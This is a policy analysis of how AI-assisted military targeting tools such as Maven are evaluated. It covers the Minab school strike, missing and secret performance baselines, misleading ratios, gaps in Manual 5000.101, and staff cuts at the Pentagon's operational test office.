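A count of strikes also doesn't show how many decisions were correct. The published total would be 13,000 whether 1 per cent of the strikes hit the wrong thing (130 mistakes) or 5 per cent did (650). Reviewers with access to the records could tell these rates apart by investigating 400 strikes chosen at random, because they would expect to find about 4 mistakes at the lower rate and 20 at the higher. For each strike, they would need to establish what was at the site, whether it was a lawful target at that moment, and what the commander could have known.

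Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that nobody can say whether AI tools make things better or worse without assessing the effects of operations that involve them. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, argued in the same article that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

### Minutes and aircraft saved

In May 2026, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee about an AI tool that converts top-secret intelligence to a lower classification and sends it to aircrews. *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports his claim that this took two to three seconds instead of 20 to 30 minutes, which would make the tool 400 to 900 times faster. But Conley described how long the work "would have taken" people, which may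 be an estimate rather than a recorded baseline. He gave no figure for how often the tool released something it should have kept secret or removed something the crew needed.

Conley also said the command had data indicating the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in 60 days, but he gave no number. Counting saved aircraft means estimating how many would have been lost without the warnings. If crews received 200 timely warnings, and each aircraft would otherwise have had a 1 per cent chance of being shot down, the tool saved about two aircraft, or about 20 if the chance was 10 per cent. The command could narrow this range by comparing flights on which the tool worked with similar flights on which it was down or the warning came late.

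Critics have also made claims that can't be settled with the public data. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress at a September 2026 hearing that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control. Kraus quotes an officer in Manson's book who described quickly agreeing with the algorithm again and again: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That supports the witnesses' concern, but it is one officer's account.

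### What is known about the Minab strike

On the first day of the war, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 people, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

President Trump said in the summer that he did not think the strike on a school in Iran was American, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. But a preliminary military inquiry found the United States at fault, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer.

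The best-supported explanation is that the military relied on an outdated record. The school building had been inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite analysis by Amnesty International that Air Force Times describes. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that nobody had adequately updated the intelligence record to reflect the change. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note and the military's computer systems did not share information.

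Accounts of AI's role differ. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled and checked the target lists, and Albergotti wrote that AI would be unlikely to make such an error. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site. O'Connor writes that media reports attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

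All of these accounts could be true. People may have listed the site as a naval base, Maven may have recommended it from that list, and an officer may have approved it without looking at newer images. If so, an evaluator who scored Maven against the target database would have marked its recommendation as correct, because the database contained the same mistake. Evaluators have to check a sample of targets against fresh imagery and public information to catch such errors.

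O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the official findings. Lawmakers cited by KEYT said that a general from outside Central Command submitted a first draft of the report in April and that Central Command then held on to it. To establish what part AI played, the inquiry would have to report where Maven's recommendation came from, whether the analyst's note was visible in the system, what the reviewers opened and how long they spent on it.

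Lawfare mentions an American strike that killed 10 civilians in Afghanistan in 2021, and Kraus notes that Maven played no part in it. Even a complete account of one strike could not show whether Maven makes such mistakes more or less common.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). To find out whether the new checks work, Central Command could put 50 deliberately outdated records into a training copy of the database and compare how many of them reviewers find with and without the AI.

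### Secret, missing and inconsistent baselines

A baseline is secret if someone recorded it but outsiders can't see it. It is missing if nobody recorded it. It is inconsistent if each unit measured something different under the same name.

| Problem | Example | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Test results for an operational targeting system | Evaluators with security clearance, published ratios, calibrated public tasks |
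| Missing | How long a task took before the tool arrived, if nobody logged it | Records of ordinary work, collected before fielding |
| Inconsistent | "Targeting time" that starts and stops at different events | Shared event definitions and test cases |

Outsiders often can't tell whether a baseline is classified or was never recorded. CSIS writes that precise data on the situation before Maven is not publicly available, which would be true in either case. A force should therefore first state whether a baseline exists, since this reveals almost nothing.

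When the baseline is classified, independent evaluators with security clearance can inspect the raw results and publish a general verdict. The 18th Airborne Corps showed that such access is possible when it gave data to a team from CSET and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. But that team was not testing Maven, and Kraus reports that the laboratory had worked on an early Maven display. Evaluators should have no stake in the system and should choose the cases themselves. Officials could remove secrets from the published report but should not be able to change its conclusions, and the evaluators should be free to say if anyone refused them data.

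Evaluators could also use an unclassified task in place of the secret one, as the West Point aircraft pictures might be used, but they would first have to check how well results carry over. For example, they could run five versions of the software on both tasks and find that each 10-point gain on the public task goes with a gain of about 8 points on the secret one. They could publish that relationship without revealing any secret score. Outside researchers could then test a sixth version on the public task, where a 5-point gain would suggest a gain of about 4 points on the secret one. The Air Force's planning sprints used unclassified approximations, and a check like this would show how far their results apply to real data.

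The relationship won't last indefinitely, and evaluators have to measure it again if developers tune their software to the public task or the enemy changes its camouflage.

The best way to avoid a missing baseline is to log ordinary work for a month or two before the tool arrives, including busy and quiet periods, and to use the same definitions afterwards. If the tool is already in use, old message logs may still show when reports arrived and orders went out. Units that haven't received the tool can also supply a baseline for a difference-in-differences comparison. Asking officers how long things used to take is a last resort, because people tend to remember the worst days.

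Without a baseline, evaluators can still calculate how bad the old method must have been for the tool to have helped. If a staff using the tool now makes 6 errors per 100 decisions, the tool has reduced errors only if the old rate was above 6 per 100. Partial records or an exercise with the old equipment may show whether that is plausible.

**Inconsistent baselines.** If two units start and stop the clock at different events, one can report a large gain and the other none from the same improvement, as in the example of the drone and the missile launcher.

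Public claims about Maven vary in the same way. In 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which ran part of the programme, said that latency had fallen by 80 per cent. Defense One (2025) defines this latency as the time between an object appearing and its detection as a potential target. Whitworth also said that one targeting cell had gone from hours to minutes in an exercise, but Breaking Defense (2025) reports that this time covered everything from sensing to engagement. Because the two figures cover different intervals, readers cannot combine them or use one to check the other.

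If all units logged the same events, evaluators could calculate the time between any two of them. The units should also work through a common set of cases, with some hidden from developers so that they can't tailor their software to them. NGA has introduced formal evaluation criteria and a standard "model card" for describing each AI model, according to MeriTalk. These could make models easier to compare, but armed forces also need similar standards for the crews who use them. CSIS cites a 2025 GAO finding that the Pentagon had not yet set concrete goals for its wider effort to connect sensors and weapons, or tracked progress towards them.

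### What a ratio hides

A force can release a ratio, such as "errors fell by half", and keep the underlying rates secret. But halving the error rate can mean very different things:

| Error rate | Errors per 1,000 decisions before | Errors per 1,000 decisions after | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 1% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 40% to 20% | 400 | 200 | 200 |

The second tool prevents 20 times as many errors, but a fifth of decisions are still wrong when it is used. A commander might trust the first tool with urgent decisions but want someone to check everything the second one produces.

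The same ratio can also be much less certain when it is based on fewer errors. In a trial with 200 decisions in each condition, a fall from 2 per cent to 1 per cent means 2 errors instead of 4, and the true error rate with the tool could plausibly be from a tenth of the old rate to nearly three times as high. A fall from 40 per cent to 20 per cent means 40 errors instead of 80, and the true rate with the tool is probably between 36 and 69 per cent of the old one.

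Even if AI lowers the error rate, total errors can rise if it also increases the number of decisions, as in the friendly-fire example. The reported increase in Maven's capacity might allow more decisions.

Ratios of time or volume are just as hard to interpret. NGA's 80 per cent cut in latency could mean a fall from 10 hours to 2 or from 50 seconds to 10. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says* reports that analysts sorted through 40 per cent more imagery in a year with the help of AI. That figure doesn't show how much imagery they left unseen or how many more real targets they found.

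When the baseline is classified, publishing a rough range for it would solve much of the problem. A force could say that errors fell by half from a rate of "under 5 per cent", "5 to 20 per cent" or "over 20 per cent", and give the margin of uncertainty.

Officials also have to check what readers could work out by combining a ratio with public figures. The Bloomberg report implies that analysts are wrong 16 per cent of the time, so if officials announced that Maven now makes a quarter fewer errors than analysts do, readers could calculate that Maven's error rate is 12 per cent.

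### Secrecy and outside checking

Militaries have good reasons to keep some results secret. An enemy that knew which weather or camouflage defeated the software could move its launchers under those conditions. If it knew that a strike usually came 25 minutes after detection, it could move them every 20 minutes. Results broken down by sensor might also reveal what American satellites can see.

These reasons apply much less to overall comparisons. An enemy can gain little from learning that crews made half as many errors with a tool in a trial of 400 cases. The performance of the Iraq cell more than 20 years ago also wouldn't reveal much about how American forces find targets today.

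The strongest argument for outside checking is that officials already release figures selectively. The public hears of 1,000 targets and saved aircraft, but not the error rate. A programme's staff also have reason to present it well, and if they overlook a flaw, secrecy makes it less likely that anyone else will find it. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon's ability to evaluate AI has not kept up with its use. In May 2026, the Pentagon raised the number of companies allowed to supply advanced AI for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure.

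The risk of informing an enemy is also a weak reason for keeping results from lawmakers, who can read classified reports in closed session. The public needs less detail. A force could safely release:

- whether a baseline exists, when someone recorded it and which events started and stopped the clock
- how many cases and crews each comparison included, and who chose them
- the change in errors for people using the tool, with a rough range for the baseline and a margin of uncertainty
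- the number of strikes that reviewers checked at random, and a rough range for the share that were mistaken, published after a delay
- scores on an unclassified task, and how closely they track scores on the secret one
- who evaluated the system, and whether they received all the data they asked for

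## What do the official test rules require, and what do they leave out?

American test rules require evaluators to study how people work with an AI tool, but don't require them to compare those people with others who work without it. The main rules are in Manual 5000.101, which took effect in December 2024 and covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

### What Manual 5000.101 requires

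In the manual, the Department of Defense lists what testers must evaluate when people and AI work together. Most of the items leave an important question open:

| Testers must evaluate | Question left open |
|---|---|
| How often the system does its tasks correctly | Compared with whom? |
| How quickly it responds to inputs | How long does the person then take to decide? |
| Its "workload" | How hard is the operator working? |
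| Whether users can predict and interpret its actions | How should testers score this? |
| Whether users notice and react to unexpected behaviour | How many errors should they catch? |
| How effective the human-machine team is | Is it better than the person or the software alone? |

"Workload" here means how much work the system can handle, roughly its throughput. Testers could therefore report a good workload figure for a tool that produces 300 recommendations an hour without asking whether reviewing them exhausted the officer. The manual covers the operator's mental load under a different heading, where it calls for "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments" of operators to inform the system's development.

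Response time also includes only the time the system takes. In the example of the drone and the missile launcher, it would cover the minute the software spends planning, but not the 22 minutes the staff and the commander then spend on checking and approval.

The manual is less clear about what accuracy means. Its glossary defines accuracy as the percentage of the model's predictions that are correct, but another passage counts the human as part of the system. If the officer correctly identifies 86 of 100 aircraft with software that identifies 90 on its own, testers could report either 86% or 90% as the system's accuracy.

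Other parts of the manual are stricter than anything in the public experiments. Testers must keep a set of test data that the developers never see, including examples unlike those in the training data. They must track changes to the model, look for shifts in the incoming data and plan for further testing after the system enters service. The companies in the Air Force's planning sprints, by contrast, revised their tools daily for similar scenarios.

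### Baselines, override rates and sample sizes

The manual has no rule on any of these. Testers can follow every procedure and pass a system that meets its contract without finding out how well the officer does alone.

The requirement to evaluate how users react to unexpected behaviour partly makes up for the lack of a rule on overrides, but the manual doesn't tell testers to plant errors or specify what share of them users should catch.

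Testers also decide for themselves how much testing is adequate. The manual's example criteria concern data, such as how varied the test examples are and how closely they match real operations, and none concern the number of people or crews. A test could use a million images but only three crews. If all three crews completed their missions successfully, the true success rate could still plausibly be as low as 29 per cent.

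The Department of Defense could require testers to name their baseline and justify their sample size without fixing either one. The test office's older guidance already recommends comparing new equipment with old, but some tools do work that nobody did before, so there is no old method to compare them with. A fixed minimum sample size would also be hard to justify, because the right size depends on how much crews vary and on the smallest improvement that matters. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the broader rule that the manual builds on, instead bases the amount of testing on an assessment of risk.

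Courtney (2026), a US Navy officer, reports in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that each service decides what evidence is enough, setting its own thresholds for sample sizes and statistical methods. If the Air Force certified software that predicts faults in aircraft engines, the Navy would have to test it again for ships' turbines and would not have to read the Air Force's results. Some retesting makes sense, since turbines on ships fail in different ways. But if the standards also differ and the tool does worse in the second test, nobody can tell whether the turbines or the test caused the difference.

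The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends revising the measures as testing proceeds, because technical measures may not reflect performance in operations.

### Generative AI and the guidebooks

The manual excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from the results of its own choices) and other advanced types of AI. The department promised to update it once test procedures for these types had matured. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, a list with entries up to 10 July 2026, still shows the December 2024 edition, with no amendment or related memorandum. The department issued a new test manual in February 2026, but it covers cyber security.

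The exclusion can apply to only part of a tool. The manual covers software that learned from labelled images to find launchers in drone video, but not a language model that turns those detections into a strike plan. Maven now includes both kinds of AI.

Generative AI must still undergo operational testing, because Instruction 5000.98 requires tests with trained operators in realistic conditions for everything that the department buys through its acquisition system. But testers of a language model have no AI-specific procedure to follow.

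Guidebooks could fill this gap. They explain how to do what instructions and manuals require, according to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. In its February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense lists human-machine teaming and calibrated trust (relying on a system only as much as is warranted) among the areas where testing is critical. But the guidebook leaves generative AI, and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning, to future editions. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a Department of Defense web page, describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as "still emerging".

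The Department of Defense (2025) followed in September with a guidebook on autonomous systems. Its survey of policy includes Directive 3000.09, the rule on autonomous weapons, so the guidebook is less relevant to software that only advises an officer.

### Britain and NATO

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its own rules, JSP 936, in November 2024. They explain how to apply five ethical principles, including reliability and human-centricity, and require defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. NATO adopted six principles in 2021. Under its reliability principle, which is almost the same as the American one, AI should have well-defined uses and be tested throughout its life.

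Neither set of principles specifies a baseline. The American manual is more specific than either about what to evaluate. The NATO working group's five conditions for human control, which include having enough time and being able to affect what the system does, would be easier to turn into a test.

### How a tool can miss formal operational testing

The rules apply to systems the department acquires, so they may not cover a tool that a company brings to an experiment. That is reasonable while the tool is still experimental, but if units keep using it afterwards, the experiment may be the only test it ever gets.

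Other tools arrive through the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster way to buy prototypes and get them to units. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that the operational test office received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of these programmes. By February 2026, it was overseeing just 15 of about 110. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that staff at the office said the services could use this route to avoid some operational testing.

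A system the office doesn't oversee may still get a proper test, because each service has its own operational test agency. But that agency belongs to the service buying the system, and nobody outside the service has to approve its test plan.

Software can also change after it passes testing. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered it to make the latest AI models available within 30 days of their public release. A mission-level comparison alone could take nearly that long. The Stryker trial's three nine-day scenarios would take 27 days if run one after another.

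The same order created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing requirements not set by law, according to Kane and Chaudhry. They consider removing old barriers overdue but insufficient. They also argue that rushed evaluation defeats its own purpose, because operators who don't know how a model fails learn to distrust it and work around it.

### A smaller test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which issued Manual 5000.101, has lost much of its staff. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memo from Hegseth dated 27 May, limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and ended its contractor support. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes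 would save more than $300 million a year. The memo doesn't list those functions or show how he calculated the saving.

The size of the cut depends on the baseline. A defence official quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 82 civilians beforehand, which makes it 63 per cent. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) takes a figure of 126 civilian positions from GAO's report, which makes it 76 per cent, but only 106 of those were filled. GAO's breakdown by team starts from 89:

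| Authorised civilian positions | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office had regained some positions by January 2026. The cyber team was almost back to its old size, but the land team, which covers the Army's kind of fighting, had about a quarter of its former positions.

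The number of programmes under oversight also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The cuts did not cause all of this drop, since some programmes had merged or ended. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per civilian position rose from about three to nearly six in June 2025. It would have been about four by January 2026 if the list had stayed the same length.

GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff had to take on programmes in fields they didn't know, and the end of contractor support disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Staff warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. Seeing colleagues lose their jobs may have influenced their views, but the disruption to data access is not a matter of opinion.

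The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argues that fielding faulty weapons will waste far more than the $300 million the cuts are meant to save. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, called the cuts "dangerous" in Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). In an August 2026 letter released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), they wrote that the department had still given no analysis to justify them.

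In their letter, they also objected that by 31 July 2026 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes lawmakers' demands for an explanation at the end of August. Past reports gave the public test results, such as the Army headset's poor performance against existing equipment. POGO, a watchdog group, has archived copies of the old reports, but these don't include results from new tests.

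### Laws and orders on measurement

Congress has tried to protect the office through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, signed in December 2025, which requires the department to request enough money for the office to do its job. GAO has suggested that Congress also consider whether to explicitly require oversight of middle-tier programmes. In an earlier report, GAO made 13 recommendations on test policy, such as involving testers earlier and seeking users' views throughout. The department fully agreed with seven, but Warren and Norcross wrote in August that it had not yet addressed any of the 13.

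Courtney reports that section 1533 of the same act requires the department to set up a cross-department team by June 2026 to develop a common framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards and testing procedures. This could reduce the differences between the services. But if the framework covers only models, a supplier could meet every standard without testing the software with a crew.

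According to Kane and Chaudhry, a June 2026 presidential memorandum made assurance (checking that AI is reliable and controllable) one of its four priorities, but didn't assign the work to an office or direct any funding to it. The department also missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

One provision of Hegseth's January order could make baselines harder to collect. Courtney reports that exercises and experiments that don't "meaningfully incorporate AI and autonomous capabilities" face a review of their funding. This gives organisers a financial reason to hold fewer exercises without AI, which are a good source of baseline data. The order doesn't prevent a fair comparison, because an exercise in which only some crews have AI should still meet the requirement.
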